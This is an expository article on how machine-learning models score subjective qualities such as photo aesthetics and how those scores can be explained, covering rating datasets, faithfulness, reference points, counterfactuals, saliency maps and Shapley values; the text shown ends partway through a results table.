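# Explaining numerical scores that machine learning models give to subjective qualities

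## How models score subjective qualities, and why the score carries no reasons

Machine learning models can rate things that people judge by taste or trained opinion, such as photographs, artworks, school essays and chatbot answers. The model gives each item a score, which is a single number on a rating scale. Photo software can use scores to sort albums and tune edits, and search engines can use them to order images. People who receive a score often want to know why a picture got 5.5 and not 7. The score doesn't include the reasons, and researchers have done a good deal of work on explaining scores and checking whether the explanations are true.

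A photograph from DPChallenge shows what a score leaves out. On this website, photographers, many of them amateurs, enter themed contests and vote on one another's pictures from 1 to 10. An entry to a contest called "Faceless" received an average vote of 5.46. *AVA* (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) singles it out because its votes varied so widely. Their variance was 5.27, a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, while *NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) gives an average standard deviation of 1.43 for photographs from the site. The comments suggest that many voters found the picture funny and that others may have found it rude. A model that learns from these votes and outputs 5.46 has made no error by the standard of its training. But 5.46 suggests a lukewarm response, and it is not obvious that any voter had one.

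### From ratings to a training target

A model learns to score from examples, each paired with a target that the model's output should match. The usual target is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of several people's ratings of one item. Many of the cases in this field come from three collections of rated photographs, which differ in what data they keep besides the average.

AVA, the collection that Murray and her co-authors drew from DPChallenge, holds about 255,000 photographs with between 78 and 549 votes each, 210 on average, and it keeps the full distribution of votes. Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation*, assembled the smaller AADB, which has 10,000 photographs from Flickr. Five paid online workers rated each photograph, and their average rating serves as the "ground truth". The same workers judged eleven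 attributes, including colour harmony, lighting and the rule of thirds. They could mark most attributes as helping the picture, harming it or making no difference, but repetition and symmetry only as present or absent (*Unveiling The Factors of Aesthetic Preferences with Explainable AI*, 2023). Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) presented the third collection, PARA, in *Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment with Rich Attributes*. It has 31,220 photographs, 438 raters and about 25 ratings per photograph on a scale from 1 to 5 with half steps, and it records each rater's age, personality traits and experience with art and photography. Yang and her co-authors wanted that record because a MOS reflects only an "average opinion". Few collections keep personal scores. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) names three, one of which, LAPIS, covers 11,723 artworks and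 has 578 raters.

Averaging ratings discards information about how much the raters disagreed. If ten people all give a picture 5, the mean is 5 and the variance is zero. If five give it 1 and five give it 9, the mean is still 5, but the variance is 16, and a model trained on the mean learns to predict a score that nobody gave. Real votes seldom split so sharply. Murray and colleagues found that a bell curve fits the votes adequately for photographs with means between 2 and 8, which make up 99.77% of AVA. Milder splits do occur. Yang and colleagues show a photograph that three people rated 4, 2.5 and 3.5. The average is 3.33, which none of them chose and which is not on the half-step scale they used. Raters who agree on a number may also have different reasons for it. One person may give a picture 5 because fine light falls on a dull subject, and another because poor light spoils a good one.

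The mean score does not reliably show how much raters disagreed. In PARA, the ratings lie closest together for the photographs with the highest scores, and Yang and her co-authors take this as proof that people share an idea of what is beautiful. In AVA, however, the variance tends to grow towards both ends of the scale, so the pattern in PARA does not hold for every group of raters and pictures. How conventional a picture is gives a better indication of disagreement in AVA. Among pictures with similar means, those with a wide spread of votes were more often odd in subject or technique.

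The average also reflects circumstances that have little to do with the picture. Contests called "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among those with the lowest average votes on DPChallenge, all near 4.8. Voters disagreed more in contests with a specific brief than in contests with no brief, and Murray and her co-authors think this is probably because voters differed over how well an entry met the brief. A model that receives only the pixels has no access to the contest's title, even though the title affected the average it is trained to predict.

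### How a model produces the number

The simplest design ends in a single output that can take any value, which statisticians call regression. Kong and colleagues started from AlexNet, a neural network for recognising objects, replaced its final layer, and adjusted the network so as to shrink the loss

(1/2N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is the average rating of photograph i, ŷᵢ is the model's score for it, and N is the number of photographs. To this they added a second loss that penalises the model when it puts a pair of photographs in the wrong order, or in the right order by too small a margin.

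Researchers commonly compare a model's scores with human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation (SRCC). They rank the N items once by the model's scores and once by the average human ratings, take the difference d between each item's two ranks, and compute 1 − 6Σd²/(N³ − N). The result ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Because SRCC depends only on order, it doesn't change if a model scores every item half a point too high.

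On AADB, the best model from Kong and his co-authors reached 0.678. Individual workers averaged 0.674 against the same targets, but that figure is slightly inflated because each worker's own rating makes up a fifth of the average used as the target. Workers who had rated more than 200 photographs reached 0.711. By 2016, then, a model could rank photographs about as well as a typical paid rater, but it gave no reasons for its ranking.

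A second design predicts the distribution of votes and then takes its mean. NIMA, by Talebi and Milanfar, has ten outputs, one for the probability of each rating from 1 to 10, and its score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its probability. Its loss is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the real votes are 5s, predicting 6s is therefore penalized less than predicting 10s. In principle such a model can distinguish ten 5s from a split between 1s and 9s, but NIMA predicts the spread of votes much less well than the mean. On AVA, its best version reached a rank correlation of 0.612 for the means and only 0.218 for the standard deviations. Taste seems harder to predict than technical faults such as noise, blur and compression, for which the best version reached 0.944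 and 0.557 on the TID2013 dataset.

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, have led to a third method. Its best-known form is Q-Align, which its team describes in *AIS 2024 Challenge on Video Quality Assessment of User-Generated Content* (2024). For training, the team cuts the range of the MOS into five equal intervals and names them bad, poor, fair, good and excellent. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025), which covers pictures and videos made by AI, uses the same rule on a scale from 1 to 5, so that "good" stands for every average above 3.4 and up to 4.2. The model then learns to complete a sentence about the item's quality with the right word. When the time comes to score a new item, a program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each of the five words, gives the words values from 1 to 5, and takes the weighted average. Suppose the model assigns 0.1 to "fair", 0.6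 to "good" and 0.3 to "excellent". The score is then

0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

In one example, *Q-Eval-100K* uses weights from 0 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. With those weights, the same probabilities yield 0.8, which is the same position on a shorter scale.

*Q-SiT* (2025) defends the procedure by analogy with the MOS, which is an average of rating levels weighted by the share of raters who chose each one. The model's probabilities take the place of those shares. The analogy has limits, because the model is trained on one word per item, the word for the average, and not on the spread of votes. A probability of 0.3 for "excellent" may therefore reflect uncertainty about which interval the average falls in, rather than a prediction that three people in ten would call the picture excellent. Each word also covers a range of averages. A model that gives "excellent" a probability of 1 outputs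 a score of 5, although the training items labelled "excellent" had averages anywhere above 4.2.

Finally, a language model can write the score out as digits. An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate or rank other texts, can give scores this way. *Next Token Is Enough* (2025) describes finding a good way to get numerical scores from multimodal models as an open problem. It argues against rating words because the vocabulary has no ready word between "poor" and "bad", and against a separate regression layer because the layer's output does not fit into the stream of text that the model otherwise produces. Digits avoid both problems, but they come without reasons, just as a regression layer's output does.

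### What training leaves unchecked

The squared-error loss depends on only two quantities for each photograph, the score and the average rating. If one model gives a photograph 5.46 because of its composition and lighting, and another gives it the same score because of an accident of file compression, the loss is the same, so training doesn't favor the first model. The same is true of the earth mover's distance, and of training on rating words or digits when the word or number is the only target. Such a model may still contain something like a reason, since a network may well come to represent symmetry or sharpness because doing so lowers its error. But training doesn't require this, nor does it require the model to be able to put what it represents into words.

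Earlier systems were easier to interpret but less accurate. In the 2000s researchers wrote programs to measure properties that photography manuals recommend, such as the rule of thirds, and fed the measurements to a simple classifier. General-purpose image features later gave better predictions. Marchesotti, Murray and Perronnin (2014) wrote in *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* that with these features one could say that a picture had a high or low aesthetic value, but "it is impossible to tell why". Deep networks, which learn their own features, did not change this. Liu and Wagemans (2026), in *From Concepts to Judgments*, find that most models still go straight from pixels to a score, and that when a model also predicts attributes such as lighting, it remains unclear how the attributes relate to the score.

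The available datasets also favor training models to produce only a score. *Deep Learning Based Image Aesthetic Quality Assessment* (Daryanavard Chounchenani, Shahbahrami and colleagues, 2025) lists nineteen popular datasets and the tasks each one supports. Eighteen support scoring, four support predicting attributes, and only AVA has an entry for the distribution of ratings. Some researchers train models to do more than score. *Neural Aesthetic Image Reviewer* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes a single network that sorts photographs into high and low and writes a comment on each, and Liu and Wagemans compute the score largely from concepts that people can name. Whether the comments or concepts account for the score has to be tested separately.

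### Three things one might want explained

The question "why did this photograph score badly?" can mean quite different things. In an older dataset of pictures from the website Photo.net, Marchesotti and colleagues noticed that highly rated pictures tended to have decorative borders, which their owners had added by hand. More than 30% of the pictures had one. A model trained on this dataset might give a low score to a photographer's borderless picture.

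The photographer may be asking which features of the picture affected the model's score, and by how much. A model could lower its error on Photo.net by detecting borders. If this one does, the lack of a border is part of the correct answer.

The question may also concern the raters, such as why people on Photo.net gave higher marks to pictures with borders. Perhaps they liked borders, or perhaps photographers who add a border also take more care with everything else. Studying the votes and the voters could settle this without examining the model. The answer would hold for those people and those pictures, but it might not hold for others. When Kong and colleagues trained a model on AADB and tested it on AVA, its rank correlation with the average human scores fell to 0.157. Training on AVA and testing on AADB gave 0.319. They suspect that the groups of raters had different tastes and that the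 datasets contained different kinds of photograph.

Whether the picture would be better with a border is a question about its merits. Neither the model's weights nor a tally of votes settles it, unless one assumes that the raters are good judges or that merit is simply what people like. Philosophers have long disagreed about this. According to Marchesotti and his co-authors, Baumgarten took aesthetic appreciation to rest on objective reasoning, while Hume and Burke traced it to feeling. A model that predicts the average vote doesn't resolve the disagreement, and its score is evidence of merit only to the extent that the votes are.

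People easily confuse these questions, and with essays the confusion can do harm. A student who contests a grade probably wants to hear about the merits of the essay. An examiner who suspects that the grading model rewards sheer length wants to hear about the computation, and a paragraph on the essay's argument would not help, even if it were accurate.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Plausibility and faithfulness are standard terms for describing explanations of a model's computation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led to the model's output. An explanation of a score is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the number.

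An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the first case with a text generator, separate from the scoring model, that learns from explanations written by people. Such a generator, trained on comments from DPChallenge, might accompany the 5.46 for the "Faceless" photograph with the remark that the idea is clever but the focus a little soft. The remark is plausible because it sounds like the comments the generator learned from. But it isn't tied to how the score was computed, and the generator might produce it even if focus had no effect on the score. In the second case, a model might add 0.8 points whenever the outermost rows of pixels are all one colour. The explanation "This picture scored 5.9 and not 5.1 because its outermost rows of pixels are uniformly black" would then be entirely faithful, but few photographers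 would accept it as a reason for liking the picture.

The first kind of failure worries Jacovi and Goldberg more. They describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects how the model reached it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Asking people whether an explanation seems right does not show whether it is faithful, because their answers measure plausibility. Anyone who could tell by inspection that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

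They also argue against treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input for which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. For instance, an account of an aesthetic model in terms of light and colour might capture most of what affects its scores for landscapes but very little of what affects them for portraits. A user could then rely on the account only for landscapes.

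## Explaining a score by comparison: reference points and counterfactuals

Suppose a model gives a photograph 6.4 and the photographer asks why. Her question is incomplete until she says which other score she has in mind. She may have expected about 5, which most pictures get, and want to know what is good about hers, or she may have hoped for 8 and want to know what it lacks. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which is about models that sort things into classes, gives such questions the form "Why P, but not Q?" It draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that the answer should contrast the causes of P with the absence of corresponding causes of Q.

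A classifier's answer usually has an obvious alternative to compare it with. A network that detects cats computes a number for the evidence that a picture contains one, and its answer switches from "not a cat" to "cat" where that number crosses a threshold, called the decision boundary. Someone who asks why the answer was "cat" presumably means why it wasn't "not a cat". With many classes, the question needs to specify the alternative, and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) accordingly separates explanations of why a model chose a class from explanations of why it chose class A over class B. A model that scores photographs has no decision boundary. Its output can move from 6.3 to 6.4 to 6.5, and nothing in the model marks any of these values as the point of comparison.

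### Contributions in points

Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, argue that the person who wants the explanation should supply the comparison. In one of their examples, someone asks why an item is worth $1,200 now when its usual price is $1,000. The explanation then only has to account for the $200 difference.

For a model that adds up weighted features, the arithmetic is simple. Such a model computes

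f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the value of feature i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. Let x̃ be the reference point, meaning the item with which one compares x. Feature i then contributes

Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and the contributions add up to f(x) − f(x̃), because the constant cancels.

Each contribution is in the units of the output. Letzgus and colleagues see this as an advantage over explanations of classifiers. A contribution to a price is a sum of money, but "evidence for cat" has no natural unit, so people mostly use its parts to shade a heatmap. They therefore advise against sorting outputs into classes before explaining them. They also warn that a correct total is little evidence that the contributions are right, since any set can be rescaled until it adds up. For photographs the unit is a point on the rating scale, which is less well defined than a dollar. Half a point covers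 more of PARA's scale from 1 to 5 than of DPChallenge's scale from 1 to 10, and voters may not treat the step from 8 to 9 as equal to the step from 5 to 6.

Take a toy model that scores photographs from two features, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 1 + 0.5 × light + 0.3 × composition

A photograph with light 6 and composition 8 gets 1 + 3.0 + 2.4 = 6.4. Here is that score against three reference points.

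| Reference point (light, composition) | Its score | Contribution of light | Contribution of composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both features (0, 0) | 1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Average photograph (5, 5) | 5.0 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Contest winner (9, 8) | 7.9 | −1.5 | 0 |

This photograph scores higher than the average one mainly because of its composition. It scores lower than the winner entirely because of its light, since the two pictures are equally well composed. Compared with zero, it does well mainly because of its light. The photograph, the model and its weights (0.5 and 0.3) are the same in every row. The weights are also the same for every other photograph, so they cannot explain why this one got 6.4.

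Rescaling one row does not produce another. Shrinking the contributions in the first row to add up to 1.4, the photograph's lead over the average, gives light 0.78 and composition 0.62, which puts the wrong feature first. Letzgus and colleagues compared this shortcut with rewriting the last layers of the network to suit the new reference. They tested both on five small datasets and measured the error against Shapley values, which are calculated with a method from game theory for sharing out a total. Rewriting the layers gave an average error more than 22% lower than rescaling.

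The reference can matter even more when a model doesn't simply add up its inputs. In another of their examples, the model outputs the selling price at an auction, which is the highest bid. One person bids 1,100 and another bids 900. Against a reference price of zero, each gets credit for roughly half the price, because either bid alone would have raised the price far above zero. If the seller would not have accepted less than 1,000, then 1,000 is the better reference, and the second bidder gets no credit. A scoring network could behave the same way if a striking subject and fine light were each enough for a decent score.

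### One reference score, many photographs

Different photographs can score 5.0, so explaining a score by comparison with 5.0 requires specifying which photograph is the reference. In the toy model, a picture with light 8 and composition 0 scores 5.0, and so does one with light 2 and composition 10. Compared with the first, the 6.4 photograph gains 2.4 from composition and loses 1.0 on light. Compared with the second, it gains 2.0 from light and loses 0.6 on composition. The total difference is 1.4 in both cases, but the feature that raises the score is different.

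Letzgus and colleagues acknowledge that using a single reference item can bias the explanation. They write that averaging over many reference items reduces this risk but does not remove it, and takes much more computing. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026) also favours averaging where a single reference is noisy or arbitrary. Someone must still choose which photographs to average over, for example all of DPChallenge or only the entries to one contest. Letzgus and colleagues prefer to rewrite the network's last layers, which requires only a reference score from the user. The procedure then fills in matching activations inside the network by a fixed rule that the user does not control. This rule assigns the largest activations to the reference so that the explanation concentrates on small differences.

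They tried the procedure on a network that predicts people's ages from photographs of their faces, using 10, 40 and 80 years as references. For a 96-year-old, nearly every facial feature added years relative to 10, but relative to 80 it was mainly the area around the eyes. For a 50-year-old, no feature stood out much relative to 40. They conclude that a nearby reference often gives a more interesting explanation. They base this on inspecting heatmaps for three faces by eye, which illustrates the point more than it proves it. The conclusion does fit common sense about photographs, since comparing a picture with a terrible one would give credit to almost everything in it, while comparing it with a slightly better one would single out fewer features.

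### References that nobody chose

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every method that divides an output into contributions that add up needs a reference, whether or not anyone states it. Common choices are all zeros, the average of the data, or something made for the purpose, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. For a photograph, all zeros often means a black rectangle, and the pixel-by-pixel average of a large collection would be a murky, indistinct image. A blurred copy keeps the layout of the original, so comparing the two will tend to show how fine detail affects the score and may reveal little about composition.

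Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much such choices matter. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz system, a set of three equations that produces chaotic motion, and applied seven explanation methods to it. The methods fell into three groups: those that measure only how the output responds to small changes, those with a built-in reference, and those that let the user choose one. Explanations from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated (correlations between −0.08 and 0.02), even though they explained the same very accurate network. Because the system's equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could also calculate from them what each group should find, and each calculation agreed best with the group it was meant for. Much of the disagreement therefore came from differences in what the methods compare, so it would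 be a mistake to treat one group as right and the others as wrong.

Built-in references are easy to overlook. If the software has already subtracted the average from the data, the same all-zero input represents the average state, which the system may never be in. Higgs and colleagues recommend choosing a reference that fits the question and reporting it with every explanation. They call their three-variable system a best case. No governing equations exist for the beauty of a photograph, so nobody can run the same check on an aesthetic model.

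### The smallest change that would alter the score

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed version of the item that would have received a different output. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who was rejected with a monthly income of $5,000 but would have been approved with $7,000 and everything else the same. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) distinguishes "what would have to change?" from "why this prediction?". The two questions have different answers in the toy model, because composition contributes nothing to the photograph's score relative to the winner, but better composition would still raise the score.

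A counterfactual explanation for a classifier looks for the smallest change that flips the class, but there is no smallest change that produces a different score. Raising light from 6 to 6.002 lifts the toy score from 6.4 to 6.401, and half that increase would also change the score. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, point out that searching for the smallest change can return items so similar to the original that people learn nothing from them.

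One fix is to require a minimum difference between the original score and the counterfactual's score. De and colleagues set a tolerance band that extends λ standard deviations of the target variable above and below the original score, and accept only items whose scores fall outside it. If the standard deviation is 0.6 and λ is 1, the band around a score of 6.4 runs from 5.8 to 7.0. The user can make the band wider on one side or accept only higher scores.

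Spooner and colleagues had already objected to thresholds because the result can depend heavily on the exact number. Suppose that brightening a picture slightly raises its score from 6.4 to 6.9, and that further brightening adds almost nothing until the picture is nearly white. A search that requires a rise of 0.5 returns the slightly brighter picture, while one that requires 0.55 returns the nearly white one.

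They replace the threshold with a graded preference, which they call a potential. Let f(q) be the original score, y the new score and w the rise that the user would like, and let z = (y − f(q))/w. For increases, the potential is

ρ(y) = z² exp(−z²)

and for decreases it is zero. It starts from zero at the original score, peaks where the rise is exactly w, and falls away again beyond that. With w = 0.55, the slight brightening gets 98% of the maximum, a rise of 0.01 gets about a thousandth of it, and a rise of 1.5 about 1%. The white picture has almost no advantage left over the slightly brighter one, and if the user adds a penalty for large edits, the search will prefer the slight edit. The user still has to choose w, but a slightly different w changes the value of each candidate only slightly. The search itself needs nothing from the model except its outputs. It can still be hard. Spooner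 and colleagues prove that deciding whether any item at all reaches a given set of outputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

Another approach is to choose a target score in advance and look for an item that reaches it. Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023) define a counterfactual this way in *Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space*, and their algorithm accepts any score within a small tolerance of the target. They reject the simpler method of dividing the scale into bins and treating each as a class, because the search would then miss every change within a bin. With one-point bins, a change from 6.99 to 7.01 would count, but a change from 6.1 to 6.9 would not.

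The target score may be out of reach. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) therefore describes the search as a trade-off between the new item's distance from the original and the amount by which its output misses the target, with a weight on the second. The search can then return an item that gets close to the target with a modest edit. Target scores also lack the obvious meaning of a class boundary, and the survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) finds that counterfactuals for continuous outputs are often less intuitive for that reason. The question "What would get my picture to 7.0?" makes sense mainly if something depends on that score, such as a place in an exhibition, whereas "What would get my loan approved?" needs no further explanation.

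In the toy model, reaching 7.0 takes 0.6 more points. The photographer could get them by raising light by 1.2 or composition by 2. Raising composition by 2 takes it to the top of its scale, so composition alone could not bring the score to 7.1. She could also improve both, and the smallest edit then depends on how one measures distance. If one adds up the changes, the smallest edit is to raise light alone by 1.2. By straight-line distance, it is to raise light by about 0.88 and composition by about 0.53, a distance of 1.03. Neither measure reflects effort, though cropping a picture takes seconds and getting better light may mean going back at dawn.

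Anyone can check a counterfactual by giving the edited item to the model and reading the new score, which is an advantage over a list of contributions. But the check confirms only that item's score. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) observes that practical algorithms do not solve the problem of finding the smallest change. They return some item with a different output, which guarantees nothing about similar items. If a program reports that a large edit to a photograph would bring its score to 7.0, a much smaller edit might have done the same.

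### Impossible edits and different pictures

Edits look easy in the toy model because "light" is a single input that can be changed directly, but a real model may take in millions of pixel values. Zhao and colleagues warn that changing inputs without proper constraints can produce unconvincing counterfactuals that resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Such an edit accurately shows a change that raises the model's score, but the photographer may see no difference between the two pictures.

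Other edits are visible, but the user can't make them. The method from Spooner and colleagues lets the user rule out such edits in advance, for instance by requiring that a person's age can only increase. A photographer who has already taken the picture might allow cropping and brightening but not a change of season.

It is harder to rule out edits that turn the picture into a different one. Zhao and colleagues try to make the search preserve whatever is unrelated to the model's output. In their demonstration, the model estimates how far a handwritten digit is rotated, and the search rotates a digit from 0 to 45 degrees while keeping the handwriting the same. They train one network to compress the image and a second to predict the model's output from the compressed version, and they reward the first for making the second fail. The compressed version, which the search preserves, should then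 contain only information unrelated to the output. This suits rotation, because handwriting style has little to do with the angle. It suits aesthetic scores less well, because the subject of a photograph probably affects its score. To the extent that it does, the training would remove the subject from the compressed version, and the search might change a photograph of a funeral into one of a beach.

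Ha and Bender (2025) ran into a similar difficulty with faces in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*. They used image generators to edit portraits until a network's age prediction came within 0.05 of a target, on a scale from 0 to 1. One method edits the pixels, and the other edits a compressed description of the face. A face-recognition system still matched the edited face to the original in 93.1% of cases with the first method and 80.1% with the second. The figure was 99.6% for an earlier method for classifiers, which only has to move a face across the line between young and old. Large changes in a score seem to require large changes in the picture. The pixel edits kept the person more recognisable, but a second age-predicting network differed from the original network by an average of 0.260 on them, against 0.184 for the other method. This suggests that more of their effect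 came from quirks of the original network.

The edits also depended on how far the predicted age had to change. Ha and Bender used the second method to edit one face with a predicted age of 20 toward several other ages. The version for 40 mainly added an earring and changed the smile and nose. The version for 60 had more wrinkles and less hair, and the one for 80 had thinner lips and eyebrows. A single list of "features that make a face look old" would not show these differences.

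The second method often put glasses on young faces to make them look old. Ha and Bender tested whether glasses alone had this effect by adding them to a small set of portraits with a separate editing tool. The predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. The counterfactuals exposed a flaw in the model, but they would be poor evidence about ageing. Similarly, an edit that raised a Photo.net picture's score by adding a border would not show the photographer how to take a better picture.

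### Who should choose the reference point

Letzgus and colleagues advise asking the user which reference point to use. Higgs and colleagues add that users' needs differ. A farmer deciding when to plant may need an explanation of one forecast, while a government setting water policy needs an explanation of the whole model. In a photography contest, an entrant might want a comparison with the winner, and a beginner might want one with the average entry. For someone editing a picture, the previous version is probably the best comparison, because both versions exist and show the same subject.

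Explanation by comparison can seem arbitrary, because if a change of reference can turn composition from the main reason for a score into no reason, anyone who wants a particular answer can pick the reference that gives it. This is a problem when the parties' interests conflict. For example, a company whose essay-grading model rewards sheer length could explain each grade by comparison with a reference essay as long as the essay being graded. The arithmetic would be correct, but length would contribute zero to every explanation, however heavily the model weighed it.

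But in the toy model, the company can choose only the reference. Once that is fixed, the weights determine the contributions, so a comparison with the average photograph always gives 0.5 for light and 0.9 for composition. The explanations are also consistent with each other, though they describe different gaps. The winner beats the average photograph by 2.0 on light and 0.9 on composition, and subtracting those figures from 0.5 and 0.9 gives −1.5 and 0, exactly as in the comparison with the winner. In a network, the figures may not be consistent in this way, because the effect of light can depend on the composition, and the method of dividing up the score is then a further choice.

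The objection therefore applies to references that are hidden or badly chosen, and it is a reason to let more than one person choose the reference. The student who receives the grade should be able to see the reference essay and ask for a different one. A comparison with a shorter essay, for example, would show the effect of length. For disputed grades, a school could also set the reference before anyone sees the scores, such as a typical essay from the same year, so that neither the company nor the student can pick one to support the result they want.

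## Attributing a score to pixels, attributes and internal components

Unlike the toy model, most networks that score photographs receive only pixels, not named features such as light and composition. Schwarz, Wieschollek and Lensch (2016), in *Will People Like Your Image?*, trained one on about 380,000 pictures from Flickr, using counts of views and favourites as a sign of appeal. Each photograph enters the network as 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, none of which means much alone. An attribution divides the score's difference from its reference point among inputs like these, and the result usually appears as a heatmap over the picture.

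### Gradient maps and occlusion maps

A gradient map shows how steeply the score responds to each pixel. A program feeds the photograph to the network, computes the score f(x), and then works backwards through the layers to find the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ for every input number xᵢ. This derivative is the rate at which the score would change if xᵢ rose slightly and the other inputs stayed the same. Each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour, and the program shades the pixel by the largest absolute value among them. A single backward pass yields all 150,528 derivatives, so the map takes little computation.

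Derivatives describe the effects of tiny changes, and they do not add up to the score or to any difference between scores. In the toy model they are the weights, 0.5 and 0.3, for every photograph. In a network they vary from picture to picture, but they can still miss an attribute that contributes a lot to the score. Suppose that better light raises the score up to a point and then has no further effect. A photograph with light beyond that point has a derivative of zero for light, although light may be the main reason for its high score.

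An occlusion map uses larger changes to the picture. The program covers a small square of the photograph with grey, scores the altered picture, and subtracts the new score from the original one. It records the difference at that spot, then moves the square along and repeats. With squares 16 pixels wide that do not overlap, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels needs 196 extra scores. If a photograph of a harbour scores 6.4, but 5.6 with the boat covered and 6.6 with a litter bin covered, the boat gets +0.8 and the bin −0.2. The reference point is the same picture with a grey patch.

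Covering one region at a time also fails when two regions can substitute for each other. If a street scene has two lamps and one is enough for the network to give a good score, covering either lamp alone doesn't change the score. Both lamps then get an attribution of zero, though covering both would lower it.

### Why "balance" has no location

A highlighted region shows where the model is sensitive, but not which quality of the region matters. If the region contains a red boat, the network may have responded to the boat's red paint, its sharp outline, its position a third of the way across the frame, or the fact that it is a boat. Covering the boat with a grey square removes all of these at once. A gradient map is finer, but it is no more useful to a photographer, who learns only that a little more red in one pixel would raise the score by a tiny amount.

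Some qualities, such as balance, colour harmony and symmetry, are relations between parts of a picture and do not belong to any one region. If a dark tree on the left balances a house on the right, covering either one spoils the balance, so the map highlights both. It would also highlight both if the network simply gave higher scores to pictures with trees and houses. Covering a patch of empty sky with a grey square might upset the balance too, because the square has visual weight. And when a picture scores badly because it lacks a clear subject, the missing subject has no pixels to highlight.

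Schwarz and colleagues used gradient-based maps to argue that aesthetic scoring depends on the whole picture. They compared maps from their network with maps from a standard network of the same type without the aesthetic training. For a photograph of a lighthouse, the standard network's map highlighted only the lighthouse, while their network's map covered much of the area around it. This is consistent with their argument, but they compared a few photographs and judged them by eye. A network that rewarded blue skies, regardless of arrangement, could also produce a broad highlight.

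One way to find which quality caused a region to be highlighted is to change one thing about the region at a time. If the region is a boat, someone could turn it grey but keep its shape, then restore the colour and blur the outline, then move the boat to the centre. These counterfactual edits test only the possibilities that the person choosing them thought of.

### Sharing credit when features interact

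When a model's inputs are named features, an explanation doesn't have to locate them, but it still has to divide credit between features that work together. Suppose a model gives the average photograph 5.0. Giving that photograph the light of the one being explained raises the score to 5.6. Changing only the composition raises it to 5.4, and changing both raises it to 7.0. The separate gains are 0.6 and 0.4, which leaves half of the 2.0-point difference unassigned.

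Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such cases in 1953, framed as dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Each player's share is the amount they add to the winnings on joining, averaged over every possible order in which the players could join one at a time.

| Order of adding | Gain from light | Gain from composition |
|---|---|---|
| Light, then composition | 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6 | 7.0 − 5.6 = 1.4 |
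| Composition, then light | 7.0 − 5.4 = 1.6 | 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 1.1 | 0.9 |

For a set N of n features, let v(S) be the score when only the features in S have the photograph's own values and the rest stay at the reference point. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, each fraction is 1/2.

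Shapley values always add up to the full difference, here 2.0. They divide the 1.0 that light and composition produce jointly equally between the two, which hides the interaction. Another model might give 6.1 for light alone, 5.9 for composition alone and 7.0 for both. It has no interaction, but its Shapley values are also 1.1 and 0.9. Yet improving only the light in an average picture would add 1.1 points in the second model and 0.6 in the first.

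The exact calculation needs a score for every combination of features. Eleven features have 2,048 combinations, and each further feature doubles the number. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a set of methods for approximating the values. Even so, applying it to photographs generally requires grouping the pixels into regions. The values then show how much each region contributed to the score, but as with an occlusion map, it remains unclear which of the region's properties mattered.

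### Which attributes predict the overall rating

In *Unveiling The Factors of Aesthetic Preferences with Explainable AI*, Soydaner and Wagemans predicted a photograph's overall aesthetic score from people's ratings of its attributes, such as lighting and content, rather than from its pixels. They used AADB, PARA and a third dataset, EVA, which has 4,070 photographs with 30 to 40 votes each. On each dataset they trained four kinds of model: a random forest and XGBoost (which both combine many decision trees), a small neural network, and support vector regression (which fits a smooth curve through the data). Support vector regression did slightly better than the others on all three datasets, so they applied SHAP to it.

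| Dataset | Attributes | Rank correlation with overall scores | Most influential | Least influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AADB | 11 | 0.939 | Content, object emphasis, colour harmony | Repetition, motion blur, symmetry |
| EVA | 4 | 0.962 | Semantics, composition and depth | Quality |
| PARA | 7 | 0.989 | Quality, content, composition | Object emphasis |

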